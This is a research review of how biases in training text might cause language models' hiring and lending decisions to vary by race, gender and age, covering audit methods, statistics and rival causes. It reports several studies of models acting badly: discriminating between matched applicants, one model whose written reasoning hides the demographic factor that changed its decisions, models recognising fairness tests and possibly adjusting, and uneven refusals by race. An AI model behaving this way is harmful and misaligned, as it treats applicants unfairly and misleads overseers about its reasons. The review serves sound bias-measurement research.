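# How biases in training text reach language model decisions, and how they are separated from other causes

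## Training stages, kinds of bias and the causal question

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, following statistical patterns in a very large body of writing. Much of that writing comes from the web, where writers treat some social groups differently from others. Companies now use language models to screen job applicants, judge loans and forecast earnings. A model shows decision bias when its choices differ systematically with a person's group, or with another feature that should not matter, while everything relevant is equal. Researchers have found such bias many times, but it is harder to determine whether the training text caused it.

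*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models for age bias in hiring. The researchers gave each model a job vacancy and two applicant profiles, and had it choose one applicant for interview. They set the graduation year on one profile so that the applicant seemed either under 35 or over 45, and ran each version 20 times, with the altered profile first in half of the runs. The callback rate is the share of runs in which the model picked the applicant with the altered profile. In all ten models, the older version's callback rate was 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points lower than the younger version's, after the researchers adjusted for how well each applicant's skills and job titles fitted the vacancy.

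Perhaps the model does this because web writers often portray older workers as slow with new software, and it learned the link. Most people think of that explanation first, and it may be right. Another possibility is that the people who wrote example answers for a later stage of training favoured recent graduates. Or the model may have had no information about whether an applicant's skills were current, and treated an old graduation year as a sign that they weren't. All three would have the same effect on the callback rate.

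### How a model is trained

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, has it assign a probability to every possible next token, and then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise, averaged over all the texts in the collection, as

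Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and P is the probability the model assigns to it, given the tokens before it. Nothing in this sum separates a fact from a prejudice. If writers often follow a mention of a 58-year-old applicant with doubts about new software, a model that expects such doubts predicts the text better, and training pushes the weights that way.

A model makes a hiring decision by the same process. The prompt contains a job opening, two candidate profiles and a request to choose A or B. The model computes a probability for the token "A" and another for "B", and anything earlier in the prompt, including a candidate's graduation year, can shift those probabilities.

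*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It was followed by 100 billion tokens of selected code, mathematics and question-answering material, and then by 50 or 100 billion tokens weighted towards long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not yet been adapted to a task. It may answer a question with more questions.

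Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For Olmo 3 it began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example instructions paired with good responses. Preference optimisation came next. It trains on pairs of answers, making the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the kinds that score well more probable. The order can vary, and for the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the developers did reinforcement learning first and finished with SFT.

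*Controllable AI* (2026) describes SFT as drawing out and formatting ability that the base model already has, while adding little new ability. But post-training could well introduce a bias that did not come from pretraining, since a model needs no new ability to favor one of two matched applicants by a few points. Consistent with this, Bone and colleagues found a lower callback rate for older applicants after post-training than before.

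The boundary between the stages has also blurred. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data into the middle of base-model training, and the pretraining data for *K2-Horizon* include roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic (software-generated) text. Some of a base model's associations may therefore come from another model's output rather than from what people wrote on the web.

### Biased descriptions and biased decisions

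The term "bias" covers two problems. In biased representation, a model describes a group in a stereotyped or demeaning way, or leaves it out. In biased allocation, members of a group get fewer jobs, loans or homes. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) traces the distinction to work by Barocas and others in 2017, and notes that language-processing systems did not typically allocate opportunities, so they were less likely to cause allocation harms. Research accordingly focused on representation. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey of the field, lists four papers on techniques that address allocation and dozens on stereotyping. Many of the bias measures inherited from this research therefore test how models describe groups, even though models now make decisions.

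*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls biased allocation a direct consequence of biased representation. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) places representation "often upstream" of allocation, which leaves room for exceptions. The weaker claim fits the evidence better. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (2024), Cyberey, Ji and Evans tested common bias measures on ten models and two allocation tasks, and found that the measures did not reliably capture gaps in what different groups received.

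The effect of a small bias in a model's scores depends partly on how many applicants the employer selects. Suppose a model scores older applicants only slightly lower on average. If the employer interviews everyone above a modest score, few applicants lose an interview because of the difference. If the employer interviews only the top five of a hundred, the same difference can remove most of the older applicants from the selection. Stereotypes in a model's short stories are even less directly connected to hiring decisions than its scores for applicants are.

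### Three yardsticks

Calling a model biased means comparing it with a standard, and researchers use different standards. Some require equal treatment of people who are alike in every relevant respect. Others compare the model's output with real-world proportions, usually from labour statistics. Still others compare it with the proportions in the training text.

The size of a measured bias depends on the baseline, as an invented example shows. An employer has a model fill posts for warehouse managers. The model receives 1,000 pairs of applicants, matched on everything relevant, with one person over 45 and one under 45 in each pair, and it picks the older one 400 times. Equal treatment would give 500, so the model is biased against older applicants by ten percentage points. If 40 percent of warehouse managers in the country are over 45, the model shows no bias relative to real-world proportions.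 Suppose also that, among the sentences in the training text that mention a warehouse manager and make the age clear, 30 percent describe someone over 45. The model then favours younger people less than its training text does.

Researchers call it amplification when the output is more lopsided than the training data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) computes it for one occupation as

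A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is a group's percentage in the generated output and T its percentage in the training data. For the warehouse managers, A = |40 − 50| − |30 − 50| = −10, and the minus sign means that the bias shrank. If the employer adjusts the model until it picks the older applicant 500 times, it passes on equal treatment and now misses the national proportion by ten points. If it picks the older applicant 300 times, amplification is exactly zero, and by the other two yardsticks the model has become worse. As *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) observes, amplification does not depend on any idea of parity as the standard to meet. A model can score perfectly by copying a very unequal source.

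The right standard for judging a model's answer depends on what the model was asked to do. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) showed six models 697 pairs of equally qualified people and asked who in each pair was likely to be picked and who should be. In one example, two candidates for a technician's job differ only in race. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the candidate from the privileged group would get the interview, citing documented discrimination, but chose the other candidate when asked who should get it. GPT-5.5 declined to choose between them on either question. Accurately predicting unfair treatment is not the same as making an unfair decision, but a test that includes only one of the two questions cannot distinguish them.

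In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that more than half do not specify whether the output should match the world as it is or as it should be. A typical item has the model complete "The woman worked as".

For callback decisions, equal treatment is the natural starting point, because the national share of older managers is no reason to reject a particular older candidate. It is still a choice of values, and Bhargava and colleagues adopt it while acknowledging that supporters of affirmative action may want the disadvantaged candidate to win a tie. Labour statistics work better as a reference point than as a target. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) use them this way in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* and state that models need not match them. Comparison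 with the training text looks most like evidence about causes, but it needs careful interpretation. A model may match its text because it learned from the text, or because the text and the post-training examples both come from the same unequal society.

### What it means for the text to be the cause

The causal question is whether a decision would differ if the training text had been different and everything else the same. "Everything else" covers the model's design, the random seed (the number that fixes chance elements such as starting weights and data order), the post-training, the prompt and the settings for generating answers. In principle, researchers can answer the question by training two models, one on the original text and one on an edited version, and running the same hiring test on both. If the age gap in callback rates falls from ten points to four, the edited feature of the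 text accounts for six points of it under those conditions. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers have to compare callback rates over many runs.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) formalise the question this way in *Rewriting History*. They call the second model a counterfactual checkpoint, where a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. They stress that a feature of the data can be a cause of a behaviour even if the behaviour has other causes and persists without that feature. The edit also has to be specific. In a loose sense the text causes everything a model does, since a model trained on nothing would choose at random, so a causal claim is informative only if it specifies the feature. For example, swapping the ages in sentences about job performance is a different experiment from deleting every document about older workers,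 which would remove much true information along with the stereotype.

Hardly anyone can run the full comparison, most obviously because it is so expensive. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Pretraining and the other base-model stages took about 47 of those days. One pair of runs would not be enough, because two models can differ by chance. Running three seeds on the original text and three on the edited text would cost about $16.5 million at the same rate, and would test only one edit on one model much smaller than the largest in use.

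In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) rejected pretraining the same model on different collections of text as "costly and unrealistic", and instead swapped the instruction data between existing base models. Nadkarni and colleagues restart from a saved checkpoint and retrain on one altered portion of the data, which is affordable but measures only the effect of that portion at that point in training. Finding the passages to alter is also difficult. Nadkarni and colleagues note that only the simplest methods, such as searching for terms, are feasible across billions of documents. Outsiders can do none of this for most commercial models, because the companies do not release the text.

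### Rival causes

Most of the evidence that training text causes a bias is therefore indirect, and its strength depends on how well other possible causes can be ruled out. The table applies these other causes to the example of the older applicants.

| Possible cause | How it could lower callbacks for older applicants | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Web writers link age with decline, and the model learns the link | Edit the text, retrain and repeat the hiring test |
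| Post-training data | Example answers or preference pairs favour recent graduates | Test the base model and each later checkpoint; swap post-training data between base models |
| Training randomness | Starting weights or data order happened to tilt this copy | Train again with other random seeds |
| Splitting of names into tokens | Names common among older people break into more pieces, or rarer ones | Compare names with equal token counts; keep the name and change only the graduation year |
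| Prompt wording and order | The phrasing, an assigned role or a profile's position tips the choice | Reword the prompt; swap the two profiles |
| Sampling | The model draws each answer at random from its probabilities, so a few runs can mislead | Repeat each prompt many times, or read the probabilities directly |
| Experience gained during use | A system with a memory has stored cases in which employers turned older people down | Clear the memory and repeat |
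| Information missing from the prompt | Nothing shows whether skills are current, so age stands in for it | Add the missing fact to both profiles |

Prompt design can have large effects on a model's decisions. When Bhargava and colleagues made six models choose between identical candidates, all six favoured the one listed first, so strongly that keeping the order fixed could make a model's bias appear reversed. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) draws on earlier work which found that assigning the model a role, such as recruiter, can expose biases that a direct question does not. *Position is Power* (2025) reports that demographic information has different effects depending on whether it appears in the operator's standing instructions or the user's own message. Yet *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) found that prompt type and sampling settings together explained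 less than 3 percent of the variation in how often models wrote about women in various occupations. Such factors can probably change a forced choice between two similar candidates much more easily than the overall pattern across thousands of freely written texts.

Bone and colleagues' study design weakens several rival explanations. They swapped the order of the profiles, repeated every prompt, and drew names for the older and younger versions from the same lists. Ten separately trained models all leaned in the same direction, so an accident of one training run is an unlikely explanation. Pretraining text, post-training data and missing information remain possible explanations.

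These explanations can also be true together. Itzhak and colleagues distinguish the latent bias a model acquires in pretraining from the bias observed in its answers after fine-tuning and chance have affected it. Missing information can bring out a latent bias in a similar way. In one test question that Wang and colleagues discuss, two men enter a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and one in a wheelchair, and the model is asks who was unable to understand the discussion. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that names the man in the wheelchair does so because the prompt leaves out information, but the omission doesn't explain why it chose him. Likewise, if adding a line about recent software training to both résumés closes the age gap, the missing line was a cause of the lower callback rate, but the assumption that older applicants lack such training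 must also have a cause.

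## Measuring bias in a model's decisions

Researchers have to show that a decision bias exists and estimate its size before they can look for its source. Most use a correspondence audit, in which they submit applications that are identical except for a group signal, such as a name, and compare the outcomes. Social scientists had tested human decision-makers this way for decades before Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known example in 2004. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, some under distinctively White names and some under distinctively Black ones. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the White names drew 50 percent more callbacks, about 3.2 percentage points above the 6.5 percent rate for Black names. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters reported a gap of 1.6 percentage points after sending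 about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies.

If a model selects real applicants from one group more often than another, it may be favouring that group, or that group may have better applications. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. The model gave the top rating to women more often than to men, and to Black and Hispanic applicants more often than to White ones. To separate the two explanations, the researchers had to give the model the same application under different names.

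### From matched applications to a callback gap

An auditor first chooses how to signal an applicant's group. Real applications include names, but a name signals a group only if the reader associates it with that group. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a study of mortgage decisions, used only names that more than 80 percent of survey respondents perceived as Black or as White. Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to state each invented applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90 percent of the time. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) points out that names also suggest social class and foreign origin, so a difference in decisions between names may not be purely about race. Stating the race outright avoids this problem, but few real applications do so.

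The next step is to match the applications. Gao and colleagues generated pairs of profiles that had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in first and last name. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead drew the characteristics of about 361,000 résumés at random, so the groups were alike on average.

Each application then goes to the model in a fresh conversation, so that one answer cannot influence the next. Many auditors also set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to zero. The model then gives nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, so the auditor learns more from new applications than from repeats. Gao and colleagues used 6,006 job postings with four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs. Their prompt described the model as a hiring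 manager and allowed it to answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a callback.

The callback gap is the callback rate for White-named profiles minus the rate for Black-named ones. Pairs in which both applicants get the same answer cancel out. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named applicant gets a callback, c the number in which only the Black-named applicant does, and n the number of all pairs, then

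gap = 100 × (b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, b was 953 and c was 443. The gap is therefore 100 × (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

A different sample of postings would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error estimates how much the gap would typically vary from sample to sample. Counting each pair as +1, −1 or 0, it is

SE = 100 × √( [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n )

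which comes to about 0.155 points here. Going two standard errors either way gives a range of roughly 1.8 to 2.4 points, well clear of zero. With only 100 pairs and the same pattern of answers, the standard error would be 2.4 points, and nobody could tell the gap from chance. Matching helps too: with two unrelated groups of the same size, the standard error would be about 0.26.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but four pairs share each posting. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole postings 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. The range hardly changed. They tested fourteen models, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a gap by chance, and two of their smaller results failed a stricter threshold that allows for this.

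A gap in percentage points is hard to interpret without the overall callback rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo approved callbacks for 91 percent of applicants, while the employers in the 2004 experiment called back fewer than one in ten. The model rejected roughly 10 percent of the applicants with Black names and 8 percent of those with White names, so the 2.12-point gap is larger relative to the rejection rates than to the 91 percent callback rate.

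### Lending

Bowen and colleagues took 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores. They stated the applicant's race in the prompt and asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. They then fitted the equation

y = β₁ × CreditScore + β₂ × Black + φ + u

where y is the model's recommendation, Black is 1 or 0, φ is a separate constant for each original loan, and u is the remaining error. Because φ absorbs everything that the six versions share, β₂ measures only the effect of changing the race label.

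GPT-4 Turbo recommended approving loans 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. A white applicant's credit score would have to fall by about 120 points to lower the approval rate as much, or by about 30 points to raise the interest rate as much. The gaps were wider for riskier loans. The higher rate would add about $35,000 in interest over thirty years for a borrower with a somewhat below-average credit score and a loan of average size.

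All eight models in the study suggested higher rates for Black applicants. Approval results varied more between models, partly because Meta's two Llama 3 models approved almost everyone. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus also refused more prompts about Black applicants, answering only 74 percent of them compared with nearly all of the prompts about white applicants.

The gap shrank when the signal of race was weaker. With names in place of race labels, the approval gap was 1.3 points and the rate gap was 0.10 points. Changing the applicant's city from the one with the state's smallest Black population share to the one with the largest added 0.06 points to the rate and had no clear effect on approval. The smaller figures are probably better guides to ordinary use, since a lender is unlikely to put race in the prompt. For comparison, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo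 and Ringo, 2025) found a gap of 1 to 2 points in human lenders' denials after accounting for observable risk, and unobserved risk explained at least part of that gap.

Bowen and colleagues also added the instruction "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The approval gap disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending laws worked less well, removing about 70 percent of the approval gap and 30 percent of the interest rate gap.

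In a presentation of the same project, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) checked whether Black borrowers defaulted more often, which a lender might use to defend charging them higher rates. They found no significant racial difference in delinquency among 1,000 loans with known repayment records. When the prompt left race out, GPT-4 Turbo's rates showed no significant racial gap after adjusting for credit score, debt and loan size. When the prompt included each borrower's actual race, Black borrowers' rates were 0.43 points higher after the same adjustment.

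Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested five open models on 197 simulated mortgage applicants. They gave each model the applicants' full financial profiles, with race set to either Black or white. On average, all five models gave Black applicants higher interest rates, by 0.05 to 0.32 percentage points. Changing the race altered the rate for only 17 to 42 percent of the profiles, depending on the model.

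With a shorter prompt that contained only race and credit score, Command R charged Black applicants almost one percentage point less than white applicants. Mistral gave Black applicants with poor credit higher rates but also leaned more towards approving their loans. With the short prompt, Mistral charged Black applicants 0.31 points more than white ones when assigned the role of a white loan officer, and 0.37 points less when assigned the role of a Black one.

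### Hiring

Gaebler and colleagues ran a correspondence experiment with eight versions of each teaching application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. They replaced names, pronouns and colleges throughout the résumés and interview transcripts, then had eight models rate each candidate from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. On GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompts, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, or changed the location from the racially diverse Texas district to a mostly White one in West Virginia.

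An, Huang and colleagues examined race and gender together by having GPT-3.5 score résumés for 20 entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. Black women scored 0.38 points higher than White men, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 percent of applicants would get a job. Black women's chances would be 1.7 percentage points higher than those of comparable White men, White women's 1.4 points higher and Black men's 1.4 points lower. An audit of race alone would have missed most of this, because the overall difference between Black and White applicants was only 0.07 points. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, the researchers report that leading models generally favour women and disadvantage Black men.

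Names can also affect decisions when the model has almost no other information. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) prompted five models to email a named job applicant about the outcome of their application, without specifying the outcome. Across more than two million emails, the acceptance rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Hispanic men most often had the lowest acceptance rate. Black women had above-average acceptance rates in three of the five models, contrary to the results of the 2004 field experiment.

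In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether models that show little bias with a simple prompt also show little with a more realistic one. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, and in a simple résumé-screening task the models showed almost no bias. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and published description of its culture. For Mistral Small, the racial gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. With Meta as the employer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but it returned when they were told to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

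Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The models' explanations did not reveal it. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Bowen and colleagues' one-line remedy may therefore be less dependable than their results suggest, since they tested it on one fixed form of mortgage application.

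### Audits that point in opposite directions

Gao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the age of the models. Their only model from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 points and men by 1.92. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no significant gap between Black and White names. Most of the later models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. But the ten open models in Bone and colleagues' study all tended to disfavour older applicants, so newer models do not favour every disadvantaged group.

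A single model is thin evidence for a whole generation, and other researchers got different results from GPT-3.5.

| Audit | Task given to GPT-3.5 | Result by gender | Result by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Say yes or no to a callback | Men favoured | White names favoured |
| An, Huang and colleagues | Score entry-level résumés | Women favoured | Black men below White men; Black women above White men |
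| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate applicants for teaching jobs | Women favoured | Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants favoured |
| An, Acquaye and colleagues | Write an acceptance or rejection email | Women favoured | Hispanic women highest, Hispanic men lowest |
| Bowen and colleagues | Recommend a mortgage rate | Not tested on this model | Black applicants given higher rates |

Some of the differences between audits may arise because OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5. But *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of the same version that reached different results. One found extensive gender and racial bias. The other found neither, but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation. Black women scored highest in An, Huang and colleagues' study, but *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*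 (2026) describes another audit, with 42 prompt templates, in which they received the least favourable advice. The direction of a model's bias seems to depend on the task as well as on the model.

Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear bias in either direction. They gave five recent models applications for jobs, loans and emergency care that differed only in the applicant's name, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. To test what this method could miss, they added artificial disparities of known size to some of the data. They estimated the size of a large disparity almost exactly, but could not reliably distinguish the smallest ones from zero. A large effect of names is therefore unlikely in these models and tasks, but a small one remains possible.

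A preference for Black or female applicants is hard to explain with the simplest account of bias, that a model copies the stereotypes in its training text. If web writers associate White men with competence and the model reproduces that association, it should favour White men. Press coverage can obscure this mismatch. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* presents Gaebler and colleagues' work by remarking that models can absorb and replicate human biases from online data, but the ratings in that study ran against the familiar human bias.

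Defenders of the account can reply that post-training hid the stereotype. Developers train assistants to avoid discrimination, and this training may overcorrect. Gao and colleagues favour this explanation and attribute the shift across OpenAI models, from pro-White to pro-Black to neutral, to successive rounds of adjustment. Their data fit this explanation, but they tested only finished models, and the base models might have had the same preferences.

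Besides stereotypes, the training text includes reports on discrimination, equal-opportunity statements and arguments for diverse hiring, and a model could learn to favour Black applicants from those. An, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women more strongly, and disadvantaged Black men less, when the applicants came from California or New York than when they came from Florida, Georgia or Texas. A model that had learned regional differences in attitudes might behave this way, though the comparison covers only five states. But if a bias against Black applicants and a bias in their favour both count as copying, the explanation can't be used to predict either one until someone measures which associations the text contains and how common they are.

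The models may also be responding to being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their earlier requests to rank identical applications under different names, and asked what the requests were for. The models described them as fairness or bias tests 89 percent of the time. A model trained to be careful in such tests might lean towards the group the test seems designed to protect. Karvonen and Marks's results are some evidence against this explanation. Company details should make a prompt look less like a test, yet adding them increased the preference for Black and female candidates. When Karvonen and Marks removed the diversity-related phrases from Meta's description, the preference remained about as strong.

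### The limit of an audit

An audit varies the name on an application but not the text the model was trained on. It can therefore show that the name changed the decision, but not where the model's sensitivity to names came from, no matter how large the sample is.

Bowen and colleagues wrote in an early version of their mortgage study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), that the gap "suggests that LLMs are learning from the data they are trained on", including a history of racial disparities in lending. That may be right, but post-training examples could have produced the same gap. The 2025 version mentions training data only as one possible source. Cook and Kazinnik say they cannot cleanly tell whether their models learned prejudice from hostile text or learned to treat race as a statistical sign of credit risk.

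Examining a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, gives only limited evidence about where a bias came from. Karvonen and Marks averaged these activations over prompts about Black applicants and over prompts about White ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction associated with race. While the model read new résumés, they moved its activations to the midpoint along that direction, and did the same for gender. The gaps in its decisions fell below 2.5 percentage points, typically below 1. The edit also reduced a bias that appeared when the only clue to race was attendance at a historically Black college. This is good evidence that the models' decisions depended on an internal representation of race. But the edit would work equally well if a model had learned to represent race in pretraining and to favour one group in post-training.

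## Ruling out prompts, names, chance and experience during use

Further experiments on the same finished model can rule out other possible causes of a gap: the layout of the prompt, other information that names convey, random sampling, and a system's record of its own earlier decisions. Researchers can run these tests without seeing the training text.

### Order and format

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two résumés from the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Each pair went to the model twice, with the names swapped the second time. Across 30,690 valid decisions in 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time and the first-listed candidate 63.5 percent of the time. Twenty-one models significantly favoured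 the first position, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking favoured the second.

Position therefore moved the choices about twice as far from an even split as gender did, by 13.5 points against 6.9. Suppose the two effects simply add up. The models would then choose the woman with these frequencies:

- when she comes first: 50 + 6.9 + 13.5 = 70.4 percent
- when she comes second: 50 + 6.9 − 13.5 = 43.4 percent

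An auditor who always put the man first would see women win only 43.4 percent of the time and report a bias towards men. If the woman always came first, women would win 70.4 percent of the time, making the preference for them look about three times its real size. Putting each candidate first in half of the trials cancels out the effect of position and gives an average of (70.4 + 43.4) / 2 = 56.9 percent for women.

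Swapping the candidates' order works less well when the model almost always picks the same position. If it picks the first-listed candidate 98 percent of the time, women's average share cannot rise above 52 percent, however much the model favours them, because position determines nearly every choice. An auditor who finds an even split should therefore report how often the model picked the first candidate.

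Three candidates can appear in six orders, so a single swap no longer controls for order. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave markedly different choice probabilities when the same candidates appeared in a different order. GPT-4's probabilities were often close to zero or one, although the researchers had tried to write prompts that would yield 0.5. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) found that positional biases were typically stronger than gender biases and could make a model choose a strictly inferior option. They treat positional bias as a different kind of failure from the human-like biases that models inherit.

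A model's preference for a label can also look like gender bias. Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" for every man and "Candidate B" for every woman, so the header didn't reveal gender. The models picked Candidate A 52.3 percent of the time, which could have been mistaken for a slight preference for men. When Rozado alternated the labels between men and women, every model selected men and women at similar rates.

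The size of the gap also depends on whether the model compares candidates or scores them one at a time. When the same models rated each résumé alone from 1 to 10, women's average scores were higher by only 0.09 standard deviations, and no individual model showed a significant difference. One likely reason is that scores can tie. If a model would rate both résumés at 8, a leaning too weak to raise either score to 9 can still decide the result when the model must pick one. The model's weights are the same in both tasks, so the size of a measured gap is a poor guide to the strength of any association the model learned.

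Some of Rozado's results look like learned associations. The models chose women more often in professions where women hold a larger share of American jobs, with a correlation of 0.48, which is consistent with having learned who usually does which work. But they chose women more often than men in all 70 professions, although the difference for carpenters was not statistically significant. Occupational stereotypes could explain why the size of the preference varies between professions, but not why the models favored women in male-dominated ones. Rozado leaves open whether the overall preference comes from pretraining, post-training or something else.

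A second study, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), tested whether the preference depends on whether being chosen helps or harms the person. Twenty models chose between a man and a woman in 12 situations where selection was good for the person, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and 12 where it was bad, such as a layoff or an eviction. They chose women for 56.4 percent of the favourable outcomes and 48.7 percent of the unfavourable ones. The models thus favoured women much more in giving benefits than in sparing them harm, whereas a general preference for women should have produced gaps of similar size. The only unfavourable situation with a significant gap was a relationship conflict, in which the models blamed men more often.

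First-listed candidates received 57.2 percent of the favourable decisions, but listing order made little or no difference to the unfavourable ones. Rozado recommends averaging several evaluations, with the candidates in random order, when automating such decisions.

A model's answer to a general question about hiring can depend on how the question is framed. *BiasLab* (2026) tests ten models on six workplace topics, with two mirrored framings of each topic. On four topics, the models rejected one framing more strongly than they endorsed its opposite, so a test with only one framing would have misjudged the strength of their preference. All ten models also leaned towards older workers in hiring, whereas the ten models in Bone and colleagues' study tended to pick the younger of two applicants. This may be because the studies used different models, or because a model can express one view about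 older workers in general and act on another when it compares two profiles.

### What else a name conveys

A name can affect a decision for reasons other than race or gender. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues note in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) that Germans associate the name Kevin with lower social class. A first name also suggests a person's age, because naming fashions change. The gender that people associate with a name can change over time and between countries. For example, Andrea is usually a boy's name in Italy and a girl's name in Germany.

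Gautam and colleagues also review tools that infer gender or race from names. The tools' overall error rates ranged from 4.6 to 86 percent, and they misclassified people who identify as Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern and North African 55 to 75 percent of the time. These errors are a bigger problem for researchers who classify real people than for auditors, who can choose distinctive names for invented applicants. But the most distinctive names may also suggest social class most strongly.

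The words around a name can have their own effects. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, five models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with identical work history, education and skills. The male versions had a man's name, "Mr.", male pronouns and descriptions such as "decisive", while the female versions had the female equivalents and descriptions such as "empathetic". Average estimates were 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for the male versions, depending on the model and the role researchers assigned it.

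The researchers then varied the header (name, title and pronouns) and the descriptions separately on 300 résumés. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, and the male header raised it in four. Where the header had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Much of the apparent response to gender was therefore a response to adjectives. A model may well have learned from text to value "decisive" above "empathetic", but that differs from associating men with high pay.

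Names also differ in how common they are and how they are divided into tokens. Tokenizers usually keep common words whole and split rare ones. White and male names are the most frequent in training text, so they are more likely to be single tokens. A model could treat "Nichelle" differently from "Nancy" because one name is split or was rare in the training text, and not because of anything the model learned about Black women.

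In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) separated these possibilities using 686 names and BERT, an early Google language model. They fine-tuned BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about social situations, whose right answers should not depend on anyone's name. For each name, they measured how often the model chose wrong answers containing a particular word, such as "violent". They repeated this for hundreds of words, which gave each name a profile of error rates.

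They then tested whether the profiles alone could separate two groups of names, with 50 percent accuracy meaning no better than chance. Accuracy was close to 100 percent in most comparisons of names that shared gender and token length but differed in race, and similarly high for names that shared race and gender but differed in token length. Race and token length therefore affect the model independently, and equalising token counts would not remove the racial difference. The pattern was weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2, two other early models that divide names differently. For example, "Nancy" is one token in BERT but two in RoBERTa and GPT-2. High accuracy shows that the model treats two sets of names differently, but not which group is disadvantaged or by how much.

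A name's token length partly reflects how often the name appears in the training text. But how often a name appears is separate from what writers say about people who have it, so removing stereotypes from the text would not fix an effect that comes from frequency.

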